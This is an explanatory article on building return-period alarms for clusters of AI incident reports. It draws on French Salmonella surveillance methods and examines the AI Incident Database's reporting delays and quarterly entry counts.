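# Return-period alarms for clusters of AI incident reports

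## Return periods, report counts and the assumption of a steady process

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Contributors, editors and automated filters assemble them, mostly from news articles. Each entry describes one incident and gathers the reports about it, such as articles, court filings or official submissions. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). If such a database usually logs about ten incidents a month of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, and this month it logs twenty-five, is the increase unusual enough to investigate?

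The return period of a count is the average time between counts at least that large. It equals 1 divided by the chance of such a count in a single reporting period. If the chance of logging twenty or more incidents in a month is 1 in 100, then a count of twenty has a return period of 100 months. Twenty is then called the 100-month return level, the count that monthly figures reach or exceed once every 100 months on average.

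*An Extreme Value Theory approach for the early detection of time clusters* (Guillou, Kratz and Le Strat, 2010) used the return period to build an alarm for weekly *Salmonella* counts in France. Such an alarm signals that a count deserves human review, but it does not show that harm has risen. Nobody appears to have published a return-period alarm for AI incidents, so one has to be built from published parts. The nearest work is by Abraham and colleagues, who search an incident series for dates when its level shifts and draw an outbreak line two standard deviations above the average.

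A return period is an average, so a 100-month count can happen twice in a year, although people often assume it cannot. If every month independently carries a 1 in 100 chance of such a count, the chance of at least one in twelve months is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 0.6 percent. After one occurs, the chance of another in the next twelve months is still about 11 percent. Hydrologists encounter the same misreading of the "100-year flood". The US Geological Survey page *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives a 26 percent chance that a house on the 100-year floodplain will flood during a 30-year mortgage. It also reports that the gaps between "10-year floods" on the Embarras River in Illinois ranged from 4 to 28 years.

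The calculations so far assume that the chance of a large count is known, but the average count alone does not determine it. The Poisson distribution is the usual first model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. With an average of ten reports a month, it gives a month of twenty-five or more a chance of about 1 in 21,000, which is a return period of nearly 1,800 years. Real counts often vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, which is called overdispersion. A negative binomial distribution with the same average but three times the variance gives a chance of 1.6 percent and a return period of about five years. The return period therefore depends on the tail of the distribution, where a short record has almost no data.

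### Estimating beyond the record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of values near or beyond the largest yet seen. For example, engineers can use about 100 years of storm data to calculate how high Dutch sea dikes must be to keep the risk of flooding below once in 10,000 years (Thomas, Lemaitre and colleagues, 2016, *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health*).

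The most common version of the theory goes by the name of peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold u, discards every observation below it, and models only the amounts by which the rest exceed it. For a wide class of stationary series these excesses approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, provided the threshold is high enough:

Pr(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

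The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ governs how fast the tail dies away. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very large values stay plausible; zero means exponential decay; a negative ξ means a hard upper limit. Multiplying this expression by p, the share of all observations that exceed u, gives the overall chance of passing a level. Setting that chance equal to 1/m and solving for the level gives the return level over m observations:

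x_m = u + (σ/ξ) × [(m·p)^ξ − 1]

The product m·p is the expected number of threshold exceedances in m observations. Hydrologists usually write the formula in years, but *Deviance Voronoi Residuals for Space-Time Point Process Models* (2024), a paper on earthquake insurance, states it for m observations, so it applies directly to monthly counts.

With enough data the method can be very accurate. Elsom and Pawley (2023), in *Extreme Value Statistics for Analysing Simulated Environmental Extremes*, describe their entry in a competition whose organisers had simulated 70 years of daily readings for an imaginary country. The task was to estimate the level exceeded once in 200 years, nearly three times the length of the record. They set the threshold at 110, which left 180 exceedances out of 21,000 readings, and their initial estimate was 196.4. The true value was 196.6. (A correction for suspected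 bias then moved the estimate to 199.4, slightly further off.)

An incident database has far fewer than 180 exceedances. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of picking the threshold. With all of them, a high threshold leaves few exceedances and large uncertainty, while a low one lets in ordinary values that distort the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison put the practical minimum at about 20 exceedances. If one month in ten exceeds the threshold, collecting 20 exceedances takes 200 months, or almost 17 years, and ChatGPT was released only in 2022.

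Even 20 exceedances give only an imprecise estimate of the return period. Suppose the threshold is 15, one month in ten exceeds it, the fitted σ is 3 and the fitted ξ is 0.1, and treat the counts for the moment as continuous. A count of 25 then has a return period of about 178 months. With ξ at 0 it would be 280 months, and with ξ at 0.3 it would be 101. By the large-sample formula that Belzile and Davison give, the standard error of ξ from 20 exceedances is about 0.25, which is too large to distinguish these three cases. Reporting "178 months" would therefore be false precision, but a reviewer could reasonably act on "somewhere between eight and twenty-five years".

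Because counts are whole numbers, an alarm can't be set to every return period. Under the Poisson distribution with an average of ten, a count of 18 or more has a return period of about 70 months and a count of 19 or more about 139 months, so no count has a return period of 100 months. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) also point out in *Discrete Extremes* that, for unbounded counts, the generalized Pareto approximation requires the chance of passing u + 1 to be almost the same as the chance of passing u far out in the tail. The Poisson and negative binomial distributions, the two standard models for counts, don't meet this condition. In the Poisson example, the chance of reaching 26 is only 38 percent of the chance of reaching 25. Ties are also a problem, because monthly counts often repeat, whereas a continuous distribution gives two observations no chance of being exactly equal.

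Hitz and colleagues propose a discrete generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of each whole number is the drop in the continuous distribution's survival curve between that number and the next. In their simulations it performed better than the continuous version when the data held many ties and about the same otherwise. *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) models the whole range of counts, which removes the need for a threshold. For *Salmonella*, Guillou and colleagues instead replaced the return level with upper and lower bounds that also hold for counts.

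Public health researchers have mostly used extreme value theory for planning. Thomas and colleagues summed French pneumonia and influenza deaths from 1979 to 2011 over eight-week windows and fitted a distribution to the highest value in each of 32 years. They estimated that the worst level on record, 12 deaths per 100,000, should recur about once in 30 years. The 95 percent interval for that 30-year level was 8 to 16. Other studies have applied the theory to monthly influenza incidence in Zhejiang, the size of SARS-CoV-2 clusters, and student absences in Jiangsu.

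Thomas and colleagues trusted their fit only after checking that the averages and spreads of their series had stayed level over the study period, a check that also matters for AI incidents. They also warn that the method cannot predict extreme events that differ in kind from those already observed, such as an H5N1 influenza pandemic. Likewise, a database's past counts of bad medical advice give no information about a type of incident that nobody has yet recorded.

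### What a count of incidents measures

Influenza deaths come from death certificates, which doctors fill in whether or not a newspaper takes an interest. Entries in an AI incident database come about differently. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, whose method estimates trends in harm and in use separately, warn that a raw count mixes three quantities. As a product:

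expected count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that an incident enters the database

The number of incident reports depends on exposure, the rate of incidents per unit of exposure, and the share of incidents that are reported. Abraham and colleagues list these three factors. Exposure is the amount of use that could give rise to an incident, such as miles driven or conversations held. Only the incident rate describes how dangerous a system is, and a count of reports cannot isolate it. If use grows by half and the share of incidents that reach the database rises from 6 percent to 10 percent, the monthly count rises from 10 to 25 even though the systems are as safe as before.

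The count can rise while the danger per use falls. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, the available data on incidents and usage appear to fit this pattern, with incidents per unit of usage falling. The paper also finds that the largest losses from single incidents appear to be growing. A count would not show that growth, because it gives a wrongful death the same weight as a near miss.

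The chance of entering the database is itself a product. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: a record of the harm comes into being and survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
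- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A chatbot that produces a shocking answer, goes viral in the United States and draws a public statement from its maker passes all six filters easily. The contrasting case is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant has the money to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that AI providers' automated monitoring misses some incidents, which come to light only if the people affected report them. It also notes that the field has no standard classification of incidents, so the last filter differs from one database to another.

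Because an incident has to pass every filter, biases at the different stages multiply. If an incident has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the six filters, 26 percent of incidents reach the database. If each chance rises to 90 percent, 53 percent do. A modest increase at every stage therefore doubles the count even if the number of incidents stays the same. A newsworthy subject could plausibly gain at several stages at once.

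### Independence and stationarity

The return-period calculation assumes independence and stationarity. Independence means that a high count in one month does not change the chances for the next. Stationarity means that the chances of different counts stay the same over time, so the baseline, the past counts against which a new one is judged, still describes the present. Belzile and Davison name failures of these assumptions as the most common complications in practice, and such failures also affect flood estimates. USGS's *100 year flood* explains that damming or diverting a river changes its recurrence intervals, so hydrologists have to estimate them again.

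If use of the chatbots doubles while harm per conversation and the chance of recording stay the same, the Poisson average rises from ten reports a month to twenty. A month with twenty-five or more reports, previously expected about once in 1,800 years, is then expected about once every six months. An alarm still set to the old baseline would go off repeatedly because of the growth in use.

Statisticians have extended the definition to cover such cases. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) gives one version, defining the return period as the expected number of uneventful years between a stated starting year and the next exceedance. A flood's return period then depends on the starting year, and computing it requires a forecast of how the chances will change. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term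 risk assessment* (2019) describes the return period as "not a particularly helpful measure of risk" for a process with a trend. The chance of exceedance in a given year remains usable because it can take a new value each year. For an incident database, that means first estimating the chance of a count of twenty-five under this month's conditions, then converting that chance into a return period.

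AI incident data break both assumptions, in at least six ways:

- A widely covered incident prompts people to look for others like it, so one high month makes another more likely.
- The OECD's news-based monitor can turn one incident into several entries, because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, it processes articles in a rolling four-day window and coverage often runs on for months.
- Press attention to a subject raises the share of its incidents that get recorded, producing a reporting surge.
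- Exposure grows quickly: Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025.
- Entries arrive late, by 170 days on average for the driverless-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, so the most recent months look quieter than they were.
- Reporting rules change, and a regulator's count can jump on the day a law such as New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

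## The French Salmonella alarm

*Salmonella* bacteria come in more than 2,500 known serotypes, which laboratories tell apart by their reaction to antibodies, according to Danan, Baroukh and colleagues (2010), in *Automated early warning system for the surveillance of Salmonella*. When several patients carry the same rare serotype within a few weeks, they may have eaten the same contaminated food. France's National Reference Center for *Salmonella* therefore keeps a separate weekly count for each serotype, several hundred in all. Nobody can examine that many counts every week, so a program screens them and epidemiologists follow up those it flags.

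Most screening programs estimate how many cases to expect in a week and flag a count that is too far above the estimate. Guillou and colleagues instead calculate a return period for each new count, and their alarm responds when counts of that size come closer together than expected. For example, it would respond to a count of 20 that should occur once in 91 weeks if the center had logged another 20 only 30 weeks earlier.

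### The rule step by step

For each serotype, the weekly check in the 2010 preprint has five steps:

1. Collect the baseline: the counts for the same week of the year and the three weeks on either side of it, in each of the past five years. That makes 7 × 5 = 35 counts.
2. From these 35 counts, compute an upper bound on the return level for every return period T.
3. Find the T at which the bound equals this week's count. Treat that T as the count's return period.
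4. Search the preceding weeks, as far back as T reaches, for a count at least as large as this week's. If there is one, the alarm rings.
5. Ignore the alarm if the serotype has had fewer than five cases in the last four weeks.

The second step replaces the usual fit of a generalized Pareto distribution. That fit would be unworkable with 35 counts, because in practice it needs at least 20 exceedances, which is more than half of the baseline. Guillou, Naveau and colleagues designed the bound for small samples in *Return level bounds for discrete and continuous random variables* (2009), and it needs no threshold.

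The reasoning is that of Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability. Raise every weekly count X to some power k and call the average of the results M. Weeks with a count of at least z each contribute at least z^k to that average. If they made up more than a share M/z^k of all weeks, they would push the average above M on their own. Hence

Pr(X ≥ z) ≤ M / z^k

At the return level z_T this chance is 1/T, so z_T cannot exceed the bound b_T:

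z_T ≤ b_T = (T × M)^(1/k)

The argument holds for any distribution in which M is finite, but it does assume stationarity.

Guillou, Naveau and colleagues work with a more general version, which extends an older tool of hydrologists, the probability-weighted moment. Let F be the share of weeks with a count no higher than X, and weight each X^k by F^s. The same argument then gives

z_T ≤ [(s + 1) × average of (X^k × F^s) / (1 − (1 − 1/T)^(s+1))]^(1/k)

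Setting s to 0 removes the weights and gives back the simple bound. A larger s gives the highest counts more influence.

The simple version gives a count of y the return period T = y^k / M. Because the bound lies above the true return level, T is too short whenever M is accurate. T also rises steeply with the count. On the preprint's curve for the serotype Virchow, the return period is 7 weeks for a count of 15 and 91 weeks for a count of 20, so a third more cases makes it 13 times as long. A simple power bound through those two points would have a k of about 9.

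Another way to handle whole numbers is to smooth the counts into continuous values and then apply standard extreme value methods. Borchani (2010) also tries this in *Statistiques des valeurs extrêmes dans le cas de lois discrètes*. Guillou and colleagues found the results promising but left the approach for later work.

### An invented series

Suppose the 35 baseline counts of a serotype are ten 0s, ten 1s, eight 2s, five 3s and two 4s. With k = 4, which keeps the arithmetic short, the fourth powers add up to 1,055 and M is 1,055/35, or about 30.1. The counts for the last 20 weeks, ending with the current one, are:

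1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 5, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 5

This week's count of 5 has a return period of 5⁴/30.1, or 20.7 weeks. The search finds another count of 5 fourteen weeks earlier, and the last four weeks contain nine cases, so the alarm rings. The table shows the outcome for other counts this week, assuming that no count in the year before the series exceeded 5.

| Count this week | Return period from the bound | Earlier count as large within that time | Alarm |
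|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 weeks | None | Silent |
| 4 | 8.5 weeks | None | Silent |
| 5 | 20.7 weeks | 5, fourteen weeks ago | Rings |
| 6 | 43 weeks | None | Silent |

The bound is loose even here. Two of the 35 baseline counts reach 4, which suggests a return period of 17.5 weeks for that count, about twice the 8.5 weeks in the table. More strangely, a count of five sets off the alarm but a count of six does not.

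### Record counts stay silent

The alarm doesn't go off at six cases because the fourth step requires an earlier count at least as large as the current one. A count higher than everything in the search window therefore can't trigger the alarm, however extreme it is. With the same baseline, suppose a serotype goes from quiet weeks to 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 cases, then falls back to 9. The alarm stays silent throughout the rise because each count is a new high. It first goes off at 9, after the outbreak has peaked, because 9 cases has a return period of about 218 weeks and the search finds the 12 from the week before.

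Real series are rarely that smooth. A series that grows slowly and fluctuates will often produce a count slightly below a recent one, which is enough to trigger an alarm. The rule is weakest when counts rise fast without a dip, a drawback in a system meant for early detection.

Other algorithms have trouble with slow increases too. An abstract reposted on barfblog, a food-safety site, describes a trial of several surveillance algorithms. Researchers fitted baselines to two years of weekly *Salmonella* counts from farm animals, meat and humans, then ran the algorithms on a third year. Experts reviewed the same data. The algorithms picked out clusters worth investigating but missed the events that the experts recognised as gradual increases or seasonal patterns.

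The journal version, published in *Statistics in Medicine* in December 2014, may treat rising counts differently. Its abstract describes the return period as the expected time until a level comes up again, then says, "If such a level is reached, an alarm is generated." This could describe the preprint's backward search, but it also fits a forward rule, in which each count starts a period of T weeks and any later count at least as large within that period sets off the alarm. Under a forward rule, the series 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 would set off the alarm by the third week, because the 5 arrives before the period started by the 3 has ended. A steady rise is therefore certain to raise no alarm only under the preprint's rule.

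### Why the alarm does not ring constantly

Suppose that the return periods were exact and the weeks independent. A count with return period T would then have a chance of 1/T of being matched or exceeded in any given earlier week. The search covers T − 1 earlier weeks, so the chance that it finds a match is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^(T−1)

This chance is 50 percent for T = 2 and 61 percent for T = 10, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as T grows. Averaged over high and low counts, the alarm would go off in nearly half of all weeks even if nothing unusual were happening. A forward rule would have the same problem, since the chance of a match in the next T − 1 weeks is the same.

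Even if the estimated return period of 91 weeks is exactly right, a second count of 20 within 91 weeks is weak evidence of a cluster, because many of the gaps between such counts are shorter than the average, as with "100-year floods".

The alarm rarely rings in practice because the bound is loose. Suppose again that counts follow a Poisson distribution with an average of ten, this time per week. A count of 18 or more has a true return period of about 70 weeks, but the simple bound with ninth powers gives only 15.7 weeks for a count of 18, and no other whole-number power gives more than 17 weeks. The search therefore covers 14 earlier weeks instead of 69, and the chance of a match drops from 63 percent to 18 percent. For counts of 14 or fewer, the bound gives a return period of less than two weeks, which leaves no earlier week to search. Over all possible counts, the alarm would ring in about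 1.4 percent of weeks, or once in 70 weeks.

That rate is tolerable, but nobody chose it. The same calculation with squares instead of ninth powers gives 0.4 percent. An M estimated from 35 counts would also vary from one season to the next, and the false alarm rate would vary with it. A user who wants one false alarm per series every two years can't set that rate directly.

### Alarms at a fixed return level

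The simpler alternative is to choose a return period in advance, say 100 weeks, and raise an alarm whenever a weekly count reaches the corresponding return level. If the series is stable and the level is accurate, the false alarm rate is 1 in 100 weeks by definition. Across 300 independent series, that averages three false alarms a week, and a team that can't investigate that many can choose a longer return period.

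A fixed level also catches record counts. In the invented outbreak, a 20-week level computed from the same bound is just under 5, so the alarm rings in the third week of the rise and every week after. If the Poisson average doubles from 10 to 20, an alarm set at 19 has a 62 percent chance of ringing in the first week, but under the preprint's rule, a first count of 20 has only about a 13 percent chance of finding a match among the older, lower counts.

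Many systems use a fixed level without calling it a return level. In Epiverse Connect's *The ‘Epidemiological Signal Detection’ Package*, for example, the threshold can be the 99 percent quantile of the counts expected without an outbreak, which is the 100-period return level. Abraham and colleagues also use a fixed level for AI incidents, a two-standard-deviation line, but do not state its return period.

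An alarm threshold set at a number of standard deviations above the average can have a much shorter return period than its user thinks. The simplest version of EARS, a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses the last seven counts as its baseline and raises an alarm when a new count is more than three standard deviations above their average. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), which documents a widely used software package for outbreak detection, recommends this kind of method for short records or for counts that should stay fairly constant. If the counts followed a normal distribution with a known average and spread, this threshold would produce one false alarm in about 740 periods. Allévius and Höhle (2018), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that estimating the average and spread from seven counts raises the chance of a false alarm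 in each period to 1.55 percent, or one in 65.

Small counts make the false-alarm problem worse. In one of Allévius and Höhle's examples, the seven baseline values are two 1s and five 2s, and the chance of a false alarm reaches 9.5 percent. The baseline happens to vary very little, so the alarm threshold is barely above it. They recommend distributions designed for counts, which the Farrington method uses.

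### The Farrington method

*A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) presented a method developed for weekly infection reports at Britain's Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre. The method became a standard at European public health institutes. French agencies had used it routinely for years when Guillou and colleagues chose it as their comparison.

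The usual baseline covers the same weeks as theirs: seven weeks around the current date in each of several past years. The program fits a Poisson regression that allows for overdispersion. The average can follow a trend over time, log μ = β₀ + β₁ × week, and the variance is φμ, with φ above 1 for overdispersed counts. From the fit, the program predicts an average μ̂ for the current week and sets an upper limit:

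U = μ̂ + z × √(φμ̂ + variance of μ̂)

The first term under the root accounts for the ordinary variation in weekly counts, and the second accounts for the error in the estimated average. z determines how rare an alarm should be. Any count above U triggers an alarm, without a search for an earlier such count.

For the invented serotype, the baseline average is 1.4 and φ is about 1.06. With no trend and a z of 2.33 (a nominal 1 percent), the limit is 4.3. Counts of five and six cases both exceed it.

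The alarm limit still depends on the choice of distribution. Allévius and Höhle work through monthly counts of meningococcal disease in Germany, where January 2008 had 13 cases. The formula above gives a limit of 21.1. A transformation that corrects for the skew of small counts raises it to 24.5, and a negative binomial distribution gives 24. January 2008 is below all three limits, but a month with 23 cases would have triggered an alarm under the first only.

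The program uses the trend only if it is statistically significant, the baseline covers at least three years, and the predicted average stays below the highest baseline count. The last condition prevents extreme extrapolation, but it can also remove the trend term from a rapidly growing series, because this year's expected count may well exceed every count from earlier years. The program then compares the current week with a flat average of past counts and raises repeated alarms.

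Noufaily, Enki and colleagues revised the method in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2012) to reduce false reports in England and Wales. The revised version uses all past weeks, sets separate levels for different parts of the year, and calculates the limit from a negative binomial distribution.

### Six serotypes over 463 weeks

Guillou and colleagues ran their alarm and the original Farrington method on six serotypes for 463 weeks between 2000 and 2008. The serotypes ranged from the very common Enteritidis and Typhimurium to the rare Manhattan, with Derby, Agona and Virchow in between. Depending on the serotype, both methods raised an alarm or neither did in 93.7 to 99.1 percent of weeks.

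These percentages overstate how well the methods agree, because almost every week is quiet and the methods count as agreeing whenever neither raises an alarm. For Virchow, they agreed in 97.4 percent of weeks, although one raised 11 alarms, the other raised one, and they never raised one in the same week. Two unrelated methods that raised that many alarms at random would also agree in 97.4 percent of weeks. The agreement on Virchow therefore gives no evidence that the methods respond to the same thing.

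The share of alarms that the methods have in common is more informative, and for Virchow it is 0 out of 12. Established methods do not fully agree either. Danan and colleagues ran the Farrington method, a Bayesian algorithm and an algorithm from Germany's Robert Koch Institute on data about *Salmonella* from food and animals. In 2008, at least one of the three raised an alarm 102 times, and all three did so together 48 times. In 2009, the figures were 144 and 69.

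The documented outbreaks are better evidence because investigators confirmed them by other means. An outbreak of the Manhattan serotype spread through France from August 2005 to February 2006, and investigators named pork products from one slaughterhouse as the most likely source. Most cases occurred in the south-east between October and December, which matched where and when the products had gone on sale. Both methods raised an alarm during that outbreak.

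For Agona, they went off together in three periods. The longest lasted 15 weeks, from the end of December 2004 to mid-April 2005, and began in the same week as a large outbreak among babies who had drunk contaminated powdered formula. The outbreak had two stages, with 47 cases in infants under a year old up to early March and 94 more by late May. The return-period rule suits a persistent outbreak like this one because each high week provides the earlier count that the rule needs for the next high week.

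The other two periods are harder to interpret. In August and September 2003, both methods raised alarms for five weeks, but no outbreak was documented. There may have been an outbreak that nobody investigated, or both alarms may have been false for the same reason, since both methods compare a week with the same season in earlier years. In July 2008, a single week with five cases set off both alarms. Two of the patients belonged to an outbreak linked to eating piglet, and the other three were probably unrelated.

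Two outbreaks are enough to show that the alarm can work, but not to establish how often it misses an outbreak or how early it detects one. Researchers need data in which they know when every outbreak began to measure its miss rate and timing.

### Tests on simulated outbreaks

Guillou and colleagues tested the 2014 version of their alarm in an extensive simulation study. According to *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017), they compared it with the improved Farrington method on data simulated using Noufaily's design. Le Strat co-wrote both the 2014 and 2017 papers. The 2017 paper applies the same design to 21 detection methods, but the return-period alarm is not among them.

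The design has 42 scenarios that differ in average count, trend, seasonality and overdispersion. For each scenario, Bédubourg and Le Strat generated 100 series of 624 weeks from a negative binomial distribution. They added four outbreaks of varying size to the baseline years and a fifth to the last 49 weeks, where they tested whether the methods detected it. Outbreak weeks made up 6.2 percent of the weeks tested.

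The results give an idea of what any competitor has to match:

| Method | Weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Seasonal negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% | 23.6% |

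The improved Farrington method more than halved the false alarms of the original but missed more outbreaks. The negative binomial regression looks better still, but the test favored it because it uses the same type of distribution and the same seasonal formula that generated the data. It would not have this advantage with real counts, which do not come from a known formula.

At the setting in the table, both Farrington versions should have raised false alarms in 0.5 percent of weeks, or once in 200. The improved version raised one about every 100 weeks, and the original about every 43. Fixing a return level makes the intended false-alarm rate explicit, but doesn't guarantee that rate when the baseline model is wrong.

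The share of correct alarms also depends heavily on how common outbreaks are. The improved Farrington method raised an alarm in 20.5 percent of outbreak weeks. If 1 percent of weeks were outbreak weeks instead of 6.2 percent, and the method's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 17 percent of its alarms would be correct, and epidemiologists would investigate roughly five false alarms for every real one.

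### Seasons, past outbreaks and late reports

Guillou and colleagues account for seasons by including only weeks from the same time of year in the baseline. This works for the return period but less well for the search that follows. A return period of 21 weeks means 21 comparable weeks, which take three years to pass at seven a year, but the search covers the 20 preceding calendar weeks, which are mostly from other seasons. For a serotype that peaks in August, the search can match an unremarkable November count to one from the summer, whereas it compares the same count in May with those from a quiet winter.

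They also argue that their method needs no special treatment of past outbreaks. In the Farrington method, an old outbreak in the baseline raises the limit, so the program fits the regression a second time with less weight on unusually high counts. The return-period alarm's search window depends on the current count. Low counts have short return periods, so their windows don't extend back to old outbreaks.

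This argument leaves out the baseline. An outbreak week there enters M at a high power, so it can outweigh all the other weeks, and higher powers make the problem worse. If one of the two 4s in the invented baseline had been a 12, M would rise from about 30 to 615. The return period of a 5 would fall from 20.7 weeks to one week, which leaves nothing to search, and the alarm would stay silent. The simple Farrington limit would also rise, from 4.3 to 6.7, but Farrington's second fit is meant to correct for this kind of distortion.

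The rule does not correct for late reports, and because the curve is steep, a small undercount makes the return period much too short. If a week has 20 Virchow cases but four reports have not yet arrived, the rule uses a count of 16. On a power curve through the preprint's two points, that count gives a return period of about 12 weeks instead of 91.

To reduce delay, Danan and colleagues used only samples that the French Food Safety Agency had serotyped itself, usually within eight days of receiving them, and left out results that other laboratories sent in once a quarter. An alarm could then sound about 20 days after a sample was taken. They also restricted the analysis to the 116 laboratories that had submitted samples in each of the previous three years, about 80 percent of the network. This kept a change in the number of participating laboratories from looking like a change in contamination.

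### From an alarm to a finding

Guillou and colleagues propose their method as one more tool alongside those that health agencies already use, and they treat the epidemiologist's judgement as the standard for whether an alarm is right. Its main advantages are that it runs automatically on hundreds of series, handles both large and small counts, and requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The present version does not cover counts that depend on one another over time or between places, but they intended to extend it to these.

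To keep the workload manageable, Danan and colleagues investigated only serotypes for which all three of their methods had raised an alarm at the same time or for which alarms had continued for more than two weeks. They then telephoned or wrote to the laboratories, removed duplicate samples from the same source, and checked why each sample had been taken. In September 2008, five samples of the rare serotype Hessarek were enough for all three methods to raise an alarm. Information from the laboratories pointed to contamination at several stages of duck production in one region, and then to a hatchery that had supplied several of the breeders.

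In the same year, the count of the serotype Blockley was unusually high. All the samples came from a single laboratory, which had collected them for a special survey without telling the network. Danan and colleagues corrected the entries and reminded laboratories to state why they had taken each sample. They could not have learned from the weekly numbers alone that extra testing had caused the high count.

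## The AI Incident Database: event dates, entry dates and reporting delay

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions and also search for incidents themselves. An editor's search can raise the database's count, much as one laboratory's special survey raised the Blockley count. Each incident gets its own number, which all reports about it share.

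Some kinds of incident attract more reports than others. Abraham and colleagues found 565 reports for 75 driverless-car incidents, an average of 7.5 each. For deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that imitate real people or events, they found 1,114 reports for 296 incidents, an average of 3.8. An alarm that counted reports would give one widely covered crash the same weight as several obscure frauds, so counting incidents makes more sense.

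The number of incidents in the database depends on how its editors split or merge related cases. Waymo's robotaxis reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and the database groups all of these under incident 1300. Incident 1236 covers an investment fraud called "Quantum AI" that has run in many countries since about 2020, but a deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys from the same fraud is listed separately as incident 1207.

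An incident also has at least two dates, the date of the event and the date an editor entered it. The gap between them is the reporting delay, which can range from days to years. In mid-November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database included two items with the date 14 November. One was a notice from the town of Toyooka, Japan, where a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall on 9 November. The other was a news story from 2 September about a Taiwanese romance scam that had begun in 2022. The delay was five days for the bus and about four years for the scam, counting from its start.

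Event dates can be approximate. Of the 144 dated incidents that editors added between May and July 2026, 18 fall on the first day of a month, compared with about five expected by chance. Two of the 18 fall on 1 January 2020. Editors evidently use the first of the month or year when they don't know the exact day. This practice alone would create spikes in weekly counts at the start of each month, so an alarm based on event dates should count incidents by calendar month or a longer period.

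### Entries per quarter

Daniel Atherton, lead editor of the AI Incident Database, publishes a list of new entries every three months. The first row below comes from his *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), and the next three come from his roundups of February, May and August 2026.

| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
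| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

The last row covers about three and a half months. Atherton's roundup for August to October appeared on 6 November, and by 15 November incident numbers had reached 1828. At that pace, a full quarter would add about 180 entries, compared with 101 a year earlier.

The first three quarters average 106 entries, and May to July 2026 has 148. Under a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of 148 or more entries in a quarter is about 1 in 15,000, so almost any alarm on these counts would have gone off. Three quarters are far too short a baseline for a real alarm, and the Poisson distribution probably understates the variation. Atherton warns against reading the clusters in that list as measures of how often harm occurred, because they partly reflect what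 the editors chose to research. One editor's search for incidents in Kosovo brought in 15 of the 148 entries. Without them, the total is 133 and the chance of a count that high is about 1 in 160, so that search increased the return period almost a hundredfold.

### The Kosovo cluster

Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to read the local coverage more closely and then work backwards through older stories. He wanted to record incidents that foreign news outlets had mostly ignored. The search yielded incidents 1513 to 1524 and 1529 to 1531. Fourteen of these concern politics, including AI-generated airport scenes of voters arriving from abroad, fake street interviews and a fabricated quarrel between two national leaders. The fifteenth is a fake advertisement that imitated a journalist at the public broadcaster to promote a joint cure.

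The table sorts all 148 entries from May to July 2026 by the date of the event.

| Event date | All entries | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 15 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| April 2026 | 14 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 9 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| October to December 2025 | 17 | 5 |
| July to September 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| April to June 2025 | 9 | 0 |
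| January to March 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 | 0 |
| No date | 4 | 0 |

Only 56 of the 144 dated incidents happened in the quarter when editors entered them. The other 88 happened in earlier quarters, going back as far as 2020.

An alarm based on entry dates would treat the Kosovo incidents as one block. Number 1512 describes an event of 31 May, so if the numbers run in order of entry, every Kosovo incident in the batch was entered on or after that day. Entries numbered around 1550 describe events from mid-June, so the batch was most likely entered in early June. The alarm would then report a surge in June, although none of the 15 events took place that month.

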